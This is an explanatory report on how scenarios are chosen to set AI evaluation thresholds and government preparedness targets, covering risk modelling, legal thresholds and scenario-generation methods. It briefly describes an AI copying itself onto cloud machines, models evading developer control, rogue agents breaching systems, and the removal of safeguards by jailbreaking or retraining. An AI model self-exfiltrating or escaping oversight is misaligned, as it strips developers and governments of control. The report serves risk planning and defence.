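# Choosing scenarios to set evaluation and preparedness targets for frontier AI

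## How scenarios lead to targets

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The companies that build these models, the institutes that test them and some governments try to anticipate how such a model might cause or enable a catastrophe. They do much of this by writing scenarios, which are short causal stories that begin with an event and end in a defined harm. They work back from these scenarios to decide what to test a model for and what a state must be able to do if a scenario starts to come true. Nobody can write down every scenario, so the choice of scenarios determines much of what developers test and what governments prepare for.

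### One case, followed to both ends

The following case and its figures are invented. The harmful outcome is that a city of two million people has no safe tap water for two weeks, at a cost of $5 billion. Many scenarios could lead to this outcome. In one, a criminal group of programmers with no training in hacking uses an AI model to extort money from the city's water company. The group has to get into the company's office network, move from there to the computers that run the pumps without setting off an alarm, and disable those computers so that the staff cannot quickly restart them.

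A *threat scenario* is a specific causal story that runs from a starting event, through actors and steps, to a defined harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying the frequency of the starting event, the probability that the whole sequence then happens, and the harm at the end.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of the three steps | Successes a year | Damage per success | Expected damage a year |
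|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 | 0.01 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| With AI | 10 | 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 | 0.06 | $5 billion | $300 million |
| With AI and a fast repair team | 10 | 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 | 0.06 | $0.8 billion | $48 million |

The top row is the *baseline*, the risk without AI assistance. The *uplift* is the increase that AI assistance causes, here $250 million a year. All of it comes from the middle step, the undetected move to the pump computers, so that is the step to test. A tester can build a mock company network with ordinary commercial monitoring, give someone without security training access to the model, and count how often that person reaches the pump computers undetected. If the developer decides beforehand that three successes in ten tries would be concerning, the scenario has produced an *evaluation target*, which specifies what a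 test of a model must measure and what result counts as concerning.

The success rate in that test is a *key risk indicator*, a measurable result that analysts use to estimate a quantity in the risk model (the 0.30 in the table). A success rate of three in ten on a mock network may differ from the rate against a real company, so someone has to judge how the two relate. Murray and colleagues use panels of experts for this.

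Once the pumps have stopped, testing the model can no longer help the city, but the government can still limit the damage by sending a team within hours to disconnect the infected computers and run the pumps by hand. If the team restores the supply in two days, damage falls to $0.8 billion and expected damage drops slightly below the baseline, even though the model is as capable as before. The *preparedness target* might be that a named agency can put such a team, with the legal authority it needs, into any of the country's twenty largest water companies within twelve hours, and has done so in an exercise in the past year. An auditor could check whether the agency had met this target, which would not be possible with a target like "improve the resilience of water supply".

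"Capability" has two meanings here, and writers who use either tend not to specify which they mean. A *model capability* is something an AI model can do that may contribute to harm, such as moving through a network undetected. A *response capability* is something a government or other body can do to detect, contain or recover from a crisis. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe each response capability as a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment", and use "capacity" for how much of it a particular government has. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that a model capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself. The table illustrates this, since expected damage is zero when no groups attempt extortion, however well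 the model does on the test.

In practice, developers follow much the same chain. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes, identifies threat scenarios that could produce them, lists the model capabilities that would enable each scenario, and designs evaluations for those capabilities. One of the outcomes is a cyberattack that AI makes cheaper or easier and that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. One enabling capability is carrying out a whole intrusion in a well-defended company network without being detected.

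*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts one step earlier, with the decision that the test should inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system's deployment and fears attacks on critical infrastructure by software developers without security expertise. The paper then narrows the threat to developers who work at the infrastructure. These insiders can already program and know the target, so help with either adds little, and the test can focus on moving through the network undetected. If the official were worried about outsiders instead, the test might well also cover researching the target from outside.

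For governments, Mengesha and colleagues use the scenario of a model that copies itself from its developer's computers onto rented cloud machines. They ask who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. The term *threat scenario* still covers this case, although "threat" is slightly awkward because no criminal is involved. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "risk modeling" rather than "threat modeling" because a threat implies an actor and some AI risks have none.

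### Forecasts, categories and worlds

A threat scenario differs from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes a scenario as a plausible account of what can happen. The difference matters because every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. Suppose half of all serious attacks on utilities hit water companies, a fifth of those come from unskilled groups, and a tenth of those go through the office network. A scenario with all three details then matches 1% of these attacks. It is nearly worthless as a forecast but may be quite good as a source of targets, since a hospital or a power company can also fall to an intruder who moves through its network unseen.

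A threat category, such as "unskilled people attacking infrastructure with AI", is too broad to give a tester anything definite to measure. Gekker and colleagues call the category a "threat model" and the specific story a "risk scenario". A risk scenario adds external details to the threat model, such as the class of target and the time frame. A *scenario class* is a family of threat scenarios that share a source of harm, such as AI-enabled biological attack or loss of control over an AI system.

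Much of the planning literature also uses "scenario" to mean a picture of a whole future world. The UK Government Office for Science has published five such pictures of AI in 2030, with names like "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues compared their own threat scenarios with these five worlds and found that every threat scenario could occur in at least two of them, though most fit Take-off better than Slow Burn. Each world sets the conditions in which a threat scenario would occur. In a slow world, the figure given as 0.30 in the table might stay near 0.05 for years.

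### Why use stories at all

People usually estimate a risk by counting past events, as insurers do with house fires. This method doesn't work for AI-enabled catastrophes, because there are none or almost none on record. Even if an event has not happened in 50 years, its annual probability could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The AI models in question also didn't exist for almost all of those 50 years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk, but the limit applies only to the past rate.

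Cybercrime has a much fuller record, though of smaller harms, and even these are getting harder to count. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that public trackers of software vulnerabilities rarely record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, there will be little new data on attacks without it, and so no baseline for comparison.

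The other reason concerns the models themselves. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail because they know its parts and operating conditions. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of a general-purpose model used in open-ended settings. A tester with no scenario in mind can always find something to measure, and will probably choose whatever already has a convenient benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The workshop participants broadly agreed that benchmarks need tailoring to specific risk scenarios. A scenario gives testers a reason to run one test rather than another, but it cannot show that the list of scenarios is complete. Meta concedes in its framework that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

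### Predict then act, or plan for many futures

Planners can use a list of scenarios in two quite different ways. In the older approach, *predict then act*, they estimate what is likely and then choose the best response to it. Touzet and colleagues trace the underlying idea of risk to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined it as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The UK's National Risk Register takes a similar approach, plotting categories of impact against categories of likelihood. A pandemic and a cyberattack appear on the same chart, and a government can start with the risks that combine the highest likelihood and impact.

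Lempert and Miro write in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* that this works well when uncertainties are small but can fail when they are deep. Marchau and colleagues use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the different outcomes.

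A small calculation shows how this undermines a ranking. The water attack, with AI, has an expected cost of $300 million a year. An engineered outbreak that would cost $500 billion and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has an expected cost of $500 million a year. A model that escapes human control would cost $1 trillion. An optimistic expert puts the yearly chance of this at 1 in 10,000 and a pessimistic one at 1 in 100, so its expected cost is either $100 million or $10 billion a year, and it ranks either last or first. Averaging the two probabilities gives about $5 billion, roughly half the pessimist's figure, because the optimist's estimate is too small to affect the average much.

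In planning under deep uncertainty, the planner instead starts from the measures and asks how many scenarios each would help in. A vaccine stockpile helps in one of the three scenarios above. A lead agency chosen in advance, with working contacts at the AI developers, would probably help in all of them, and a government can set one up before the optimist and the pessimist agree. A *decision rule* makes this reasoning explicit by turning ratings across scenarios into a list of priorities, for example "fund first whatever helps in the most scenarios and backfires in none".

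Mengesha and colleagues, who favour this approach for AI, cite British pandemic planning. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners were right to expect a pandemic, but they prepared for the wrong kind and did not anticipate the symptomless transmission that marked COVID-19.

There is a good case for keeping probabilities, however. Marchau and colleagues report a long dispute among climate researchers, some of whom hold that the science cannot support reliable probabilities, while others reply that if researchers give none, non-experts will make up their own. Murray and colleagues add that a number can turn out visibly wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise occurs, somebody has to re-examine the model. Choosing scenarios without probabilities also still involves some judgement of likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues took their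 four scenario classes from those that existing writing treats as especially concerning, and that concern surely depends on some view of what could plausibly happen.

The sensible approach depends on the decision. If a model is due for release next month, a developer can measure some of the inputs to an estimate of uplift, so even a rough estimate is worth having. Legal powers and trained teams take years to build, so the case for choosing measures that work across many possible futures is much stronger for them.

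The two approaches also need different kinds of *scenario set*, meaning the scenarios that planners keep from the candidates and use to derive targets. Predict then act needs scenarios that analysts can quantify and compare. It also needs high *coverage*, the share of the possible paths to harm that the set represents, because the estimated total omits any path that nobody modelled. Planning under deep uncertainty needs varied scenarios. Planners declare an *axis*, a dimension such as intended or unintended harm, and look for scenarios at both ends of it, including some they think unlikely, because a measure tested only against similar scenarios will look more robust than it is.

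Each scenario also has a *weight*, which is how much it influences the targets. In predict-then-act planning, planners set weights explicitly, based on likelihood and impact. If they don't assign weights, the mix of scenarios does so implicitly. For example, a set with ten cyberattacks and one outbreak will favour measures against cyberattacks.

### If-then commitments

AI developers have found a way to partly avoid the argument about timing. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are ready. Karnofsky's example of X is the ability to walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Someone who expects that ability within a year and someone who never expects it can both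 accept the promise, since the sceptic expects it to require little beyond testing. The promise also gives evaluation designers the clear aim of finding out how close a model is to X.

Developers' policies usually express X as a *capability threshold*, a level of model capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which give a number for an unacceptable likelihood or severity, and from compute thresholds, which are based on the computing power used in training.

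With thresholds, developers don't need to predict when a capability will arrive, but they still need scenarios to decide which capabilities should have a threshold. The "then" half is also less firm than it looked in 2024. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was a collective action problem, since a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind and less responsible ones could take the lead. Mengesha and colleagues see a further gap, because a developer's threshold triggers only the developer's measures and leaves open what the state should do to verify the result, compel action or respond to a crisis. Preparedness targets have to cover those state actions.

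### The order of the work

Planners first decide which harms count, how severe they must be and how soon they might come. The law now influences these decisions for some developers. Planners then generate more candidate scenarios than they can use and select a working set. Next, they decide how much weight each scenario carries, or let the mix of scenarios in the set determine the weights. They then derive the targets for models and for governments. Finally, they revise the set, ideally when signposts they agreed on in advance appear, because a fixed set becomes outdated, as the US National Planning Scenarios of the mid-2000s did.

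In practice, people go back and forth between defining the risk and deriving the critical capabilities. Gekker and colleagues observe that the two usually happen at the same time. In the water case, an engineer might tell the planners that most water companies keep their pump computers entirely separate from the office network. The planners would then need to rewrite the second step of the story and the test that came from it.

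## Deciding which harms, how severe and how soon

Planners have to choose the harms, their severity and the time horizon. They also have to settle which decision the scenarios will inform, how likely a harm must be to be included, and whose actions to consider. Each of these choices rules out some scenarios before anyone has thought of them.

### The decision to be served

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs scenarios in which that model makes a difference, while a health ministry deciding how much vaccine to buy needs any scenario in which many people fall ill, whether or not AI played a part. An outbreak caused by a skilled state laboratory without AI is therefore very relevant to the ministry but not to the developer. Planners who reuse a scenario set built for someone else's decision will also omit whatever it omits, which may include scenarios they need.

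In Europe, the law largely defines the decision. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to manage "systemic" risks, and most large developers comply through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers start in August 2026.

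Measure 2.1 of the Code requires signatories to identify the systemic risks that could stem from a model, and Measure 2.2 requires them to develop scenarios for those risks. The four risks the Code specifies are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation (distorting what people believe or do on a large scale), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider then estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. The provider repeats this until every identified risk is acceptable, so the process leaves out any risk that nobody identified at the start.

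### Which harms developers admit

Developers had written their own lists before the Code existed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety frameworks of the industry body's members, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and gives four features of a risk that belongs in one:

- The model adds to the risk, compared with existing tools such as search engines.
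- The harm could be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be immediate or irreversible, so that developers might have no time to react.

The last of these excludes harms that build up slowly, such as job losses or growing dependence on AI advice. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had much the same list but also required the risk to be measurable, which excludes harms nobody yet knows how to test for.

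Three domains meet these conditions in the Forum's view: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which covers models that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework includes at least two of the three. The EU's four risks are roughly these three plus manipulation. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a list of five priorities in September 2026. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, they are cyberattacks, democratic instability, misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. The lists mostly agree on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and differ on harms to politics and public debate.

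### How severe

Commentators often summarise California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, as covering AI risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is both wider and narrower than that. It is wider because the 50 people can be dead or seriously injured. It is narrower because the harm must come from a single incident, the $1 billion must be damage to property or loss of it, and the model must have done one of three things:

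- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition also excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity.

The hypothetical water attack from the previous section would cost $5 billion, five times the floor, but would probably still fall outside this definition. The criminals direct the model themselves, so there is some human oversight, and much of the cost of two weeks without tap water is lost business, which may not count as loss of property. If the criminals gave an AI agent the target and left it to work alone, human oversight would no longer rule out the attack.

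New York's RAISE Act started with a higher threshold, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically. California's figure also fell, from "more than 100 people" in one State Assembly analysis of a draft of SB 53 to 50 in a later Assembly analysis. Legislators in both states halved the number of people but left the $1 billion unchanged, so they probably hadn't worked out a ratio between the two.

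Other bodies set much higher thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI set its threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as quoted in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* by the risk researcher Andrew Maynard (Future of Being Human). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave 272 experts a scale on which "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths.

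| Source of the floor | People | Money | Does the $5 billion water attack reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Only if enough of the cost counts as property |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars | No |
| UK National Risk Register, top impact level | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds | No |
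| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | No |

Each floor also implies an exchange rate between people and money. In California, $1 billion counts the same as 50 people, or $20 million a person. On the experts' scale, $100 billion counts the same as a million deaths, or $100,000 a death. Financial disasters therefore reach the top of that scale far more easily than deadly ones. An incident with 51 deaths would meet California's definition of catastrophic but rank two steps below the top of the experts' scale.

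A floor for single incidents also excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents. If criminals use AI to commit 10,000 frauds of $1 million each, the victims lose $10 billion in total, but no single incident comes near $1 billion.

### How likely, and how soon

The UK has the best-documented likelihood floor. Its government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to an undated official description of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, a risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years to qualify, generally meaning evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. (The document also gives this as 0.00001%, a slip for 0.001%.) Attacks could instead qualify through credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability and that the UK was vulnerable.

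The UK therefore did not exclude every risk below 1 in 100,000. A terrorist plot could qualify on intelligence about the plotters. If an AI system escaped human control without anyone intending it, there would be no plotters, so assessors would have needed evidence of how probable the escape was, and there is very little such evidence for an unprecedented event. The method also let officials set a risk aside because they had too little evidence to assess it, or because a more likely risk had similar consequences.

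The floor is low enough that it rarely matters. All three scenarios compared in the previous section would pass, even with the optimist's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for loss of control. The floor starts to matter for extreme harms. For example, a catastrophe that cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and had a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000 would be excluded, even though its expected cost of $500 million a year equals that of the engineered outbreak.

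The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks. A UK Parliament committee found in 2021 that the government included risks according to their likelihood over the next two years. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) uses five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious risks, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* keeps this split because malicious threats can change much more quickly. It is unclear whether the 1 in 100,000 floor still applies, because the lowest band on the published scale is "less than 0.2%", with no minimum, and the full assessment is secret. If it does, the floor is about 0.005% over five years, so the lowest band covers a fortyfold range of likelihood.

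The length of the horizon can change a risk's rank. If the yearly chance of some AI-enabled attack is 0.1% now and doubles every year, the total chance is about 0.3% over two years, which scores 2 out of 5 on the UK scale, and about 3.1% over five years, which scores 3. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), Lord Rees argued that two years is too short a horizon for threats that may be rising every year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks, and that the government should plan perhaps 20 years ahead.

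The government's reason for the shorter period is fair if the aim is an accurate estimate, but not if the aim is to be ready. If a repair team for water companies takes three years to recruit and train, an assessment that looks two years ahead will identify the need too late. Preparedness assessments should look at least as far ahead as the slowest response takes to build. A developer deciding on a single release can reasonably look less far ahead, though it also has to allow for how long people will keep using the model.

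The UK also separates "acute" risks, which are sudden events, from "chronic" ones, which cause harm over years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) includes AI among its 26 chronic risks. The register includes AI mainly as something that makes other events worse, and officials responsible for each acute risk have to show how AI affects it. This approach works well enough for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, which the government added to the register in July 2026. The same update added interference in the democratic process, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced. The approach works less well for loss of control, which can happen suddenly but was not among the 89 risks in the 2025 edition or the additions that the 2026 guide describes.

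### Whose actions count

Developers mostly consider people outside the company who might misuse a model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI frameworks focus more on misuse than aviation safety rules do, and that for CBRN threats developers look particularly at people with few resources who could do what only a few well-resourced states could do before. This focus follows from the condition that the model must add to the risk, since a novice usually gains more from help than an expert does. But it can mislead, because an expert who gains only a little may still be far more likely to succeed than a novice. Planners should therefore check skilled actors before dropping a scenario.

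Governments and AI companies appear much less often as possible sources of harm. California, for example, explicitly excludes lawful federal activity. One of the 24 risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues is the concentration of power in groups that own or have access to powerful AI systems. The actors in such a scenario would probably include the organisations that write the lists.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

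That study is the largest attempt so far to rank AI risks. Its 24 risks come from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. In late 2025 the researchers ran three rounds of a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated the severity of risks in their own area, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), for the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations add no new AI safeguards and once assuming that they add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

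| Risk | Mean severity, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the order within the top five means very little. The probabilities differ more, but they depend heavily on how the scale defines catastrophe. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across that threshold. They also suspect that some experts concentrated on financial loss because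 it was easier to quantify. The scale equates $100,000 of loss with one death, so this would raise the probabilities considerably. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

The wording of the question also changed the ranking. When the researchers asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose that risk.

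For scoping, the study is more useful as a check for omissions than as a ranking. Two of the top five risks are on every developer's list in some form: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics is a cause of harm rather than a harm, so it belongs inside scenarios, for example as the reason a developer cut its testing short. The other two, power centralisation and false information, are harms outside the three domains on which the industry agrees. Two more risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic safeguards: environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Both would fail the developers' condition about speed.

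### The short list and what it leaves out

There are good reasons to keep the list short. A company can hardly commit to withholding a model without specifying the test result that would make it do so. The Frontier Model Forum adds that many developers already have broader policies for other risks, and that countries generally agree about the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks but may differ by culture on other AI harms. A long list also leaves testers less time for each risk. Ten well-designed tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are probably more useful than one weak test for each of the 24 risks.

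Maynard argues that harms outside the list become "orphan risks", which no one has publicly committed to manage. He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and found four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's own framework: whether the company can measure the risk, how severe the harm is, whether anyone can audit the result, and how much acting on the risk would disadvantage the company against competitors. He calls the gap between a company's own list and the regulators' list the "safety differential".

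Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion as unsuited to a framework about specified severe harms, and said it would rely on usage policies and investigations of misuse. The document OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its Californian and European obligations again covered much of the same risk, under the name "harmful manipulation". Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the meantime; the main change was that regulators had begun to influence which risks OpenAI listed.

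This history is good evidence that the harms on a list depend on who writes it, but weaker evidence that persuasion ever needed a threshold at which development stops. OpenAI kept working on the problem after April 2025, though outsiders lost a published commitment they could check. The pattern is not universal, since Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The legal route also has limits, because OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory.

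Some harms are worth preparing for even though they are unsuitable for a model test. It is unclear what a tester would measure to find out whether a model concentrates power, but a government can decide now which competition or emergency powers it would need. Planners can therefore keep a short list of harms for decisions about releasing models and a longer one for preparedness, provided that someone records what the short list leaves out. The older UK method similarly put risks that missed its thresholds "under review" for future consideration. For persuasion in 2025, such a record might have included the reason for exclusion (no agreed measure of severe harm), the team responsible in the meantime, and the evidence that would return it to the short list, such as investigators tracing a large shift in votes in an election to AI-written messages.

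## Generating candidates and choosing a working set

Once planners have set the scope, they need candidate scenarios and a way to cut them to a number experts can study. They can work back from a disaster, work forward from an AI system, collect stories others have published, or sample past incidents. Each method misses different scenarios, so the choice of method limits what the set can include.

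### Working back from an outcome

In *fault tree analysis*, an analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top of a page, asks what could directly cause it, and then asks the same question about each cause. Some causes have to occur together, and others are enough by themselves. In the water example, the city loses its supply if attackers disable the pump computers and the staff cannot run the pumps by hand. Suppose attackers can reach the computers through either the office network or a contractor's equipment, and manual operation can fail either because the company has removed the controls or because nobody on duty knows how to use them. The tree then has 2 × 2 = 4 combinations that lead to the outcome, and each is a candidate scenario.

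In a *pre-mortem*, a looser version of this, people assume that a failure has already happened and explain how it came about. Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published one on AI in October 2026. Co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, explains it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The assumed failure is an AI-enabled terrorist incident with casualties or damage above the thresholds in frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53.

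Casper thinks the kind of harm and the kind of model involved in such an incident are fairly predictable. The harm would probably be biological, chemical or cyber, the risks that companies and government institutes already concentrate on. The model would probably be either an open-weight one, which anyone can download, or a closed one with poor safeguards. Attackers misuse a closed model by tricking it with prompts. They can use an open model as it is, retrain it to remove its refusals for at most a few thousand dollars, or download a version that someone else has already retrained. Combining these four routes with the three kinds of harm gives a manageable list of 12 candidates.

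Working backwards is limited because analysts only find paths to the outcome they started with. A tree with terrorism at the top has no branch for unintended harm, so it would miss cases like the one in Harvard Gazette's introduction to the interview, where rogue AI agents from four companies reportedly breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. To include such cases, analysts would have to think of a different outcome and build a second tree from it.

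### Working forward from a system

*Event tree analysis* works in the opposite direction. An analyst picks a starting event and adds a branch at each point with two possible outcomes. If an intruder enters the water company's office network, an alarm may or may not sound, the staff may or may not disconnect the pumps in time, and manual operation may or may not work. These three questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 branches, most of which stop well before the city runs out of water. The harmless branches show preparedness planners which safeguards stop the sequence. However, someone still has to choose the starting event, and the tree grows quickly, with ten questions giving 1,024 branches.

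*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, starts from a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. The analyst then takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Suppose an AI agent sets the water pressure in the city's pipes:

- It fails to raise the pressure when firefighters need it.
- It raises the pressure while a crew is repairing a pipe.
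- It raises the pressure too early or too late.
- It keeps the pressure high for too long, or lowers it too soon.

The analyst then works out how each of these could happen, including when every component works as intended. STPA can therefore find accidents that involve no attacker and no broken part. But it depends on the diagram. A water company can draw one for its own agent, while the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the systems that customers will connect it to.

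Murray and colleagues describe a forward method designed for AI, the probabilistic risk assessment of Wisakanto and colleagues (2025). Analysts start with a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its *affordances*, meaning the tools and access it has. They identify hazards among these and trace each one to a possible harm, allowing for factors that could make it worse, such as attackers who exploit the model. Murray and colleagues consider this systematic but warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from. For example, combining 20 capabilities, 10 fields and 10 affordances would give 2,000 starting points before analysts traced any paths to harm.

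### Collecting stories and incidents

Planners can avoid much of this work by using scenarios that already exist. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, drew its scenarios from 130 works by academia, think tanks and government agencies, using three filters. The first kept passages that described in detail the events leading to an outcome, or gave a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it. The second kept those that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the EU Code of Practice's. These two filters left 40 scenarios. The third kept only the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate their economic cost.

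Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two involve disruption of critical infrastructure, two involve engineered pandemics, and one each involves war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the last filter may slightly favour extinction because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humans because it was too uncertain for their method. The least costly scenario would cost about $30 billion, roughly 20 times the $1.4 billion floor they use for a national-level event. None of the 12 is therefore an example of "deviation", the mildest of the three degrees of loss of control they define.

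They plot the scenarios by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. Because persistence was too difficult to cost separately, they used the same dollar figure for both, so the chart effectively has one dimension. This matters little for their purpose, which was to clarify what people mean by loss of control. Someone using the 12 scenarios to set targets would have to be more careful, because people rarely write scenarios to cover all the possibilities. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says people usually write them to communicate risks, answer research questions and argue for particular policies, and describes the resulting scenarios as "much more illustrative than comprehensive".

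One advantage of basing scenarios on past incidents is that the incidents really happened. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues build on, used more than 12,000 cyber incidents involving AI to find typical attacks. A sample that large can show which attacks are common, but it can't include attacks that nobody has tried yet. Murray and colleagues also consider AI incident reports too scarce for solid quantitative analysis, and point out that old reports may be of little use for understanding new models. There are hardly any biological weapons incidents to sample.

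### From 560 combinations to nine

Murray's team at the research organisation SaferAI combined several of these methods in a study of AI-enabled cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They considered describing each attack by its actor, target, type and intent, and by the target's level of defence. They dropped intent and level of defence because the target largely determines the defences, and the actor and type of attack together determine the intent.

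For each remaining dimension, they started from an existing list so that others could repeat the exercise. A scale from the research institute RAND divides cyber operations into five levels, from hobbyists' attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The American and British governments publish lists of critical infrastructure sectors, and the American list has 16. Rodriguez and colleagues sort attacks into seven types, such as phishing and denial of service. These lists produce 560 combinations (5 × 16 × 7), which matches the number in the team's methodology paper.

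The team then simplified the lists. They merged the sectors into four groups of targets with similar weaknesses and similar appeal to attackers:

- financially attractive and data-rich organisations, such as banks and hospitals
- targets of espionage, such as defence companies and government offices
- critical infrastructure that relies on industrial control systems, such as energy and water
- transport and emergency services.

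They also reworked the attack types with cybersecurity experts, because several were only single steps in an attack. Phishing, for example, may get an attacker into a network, but the harm comes from what the attacker does next.

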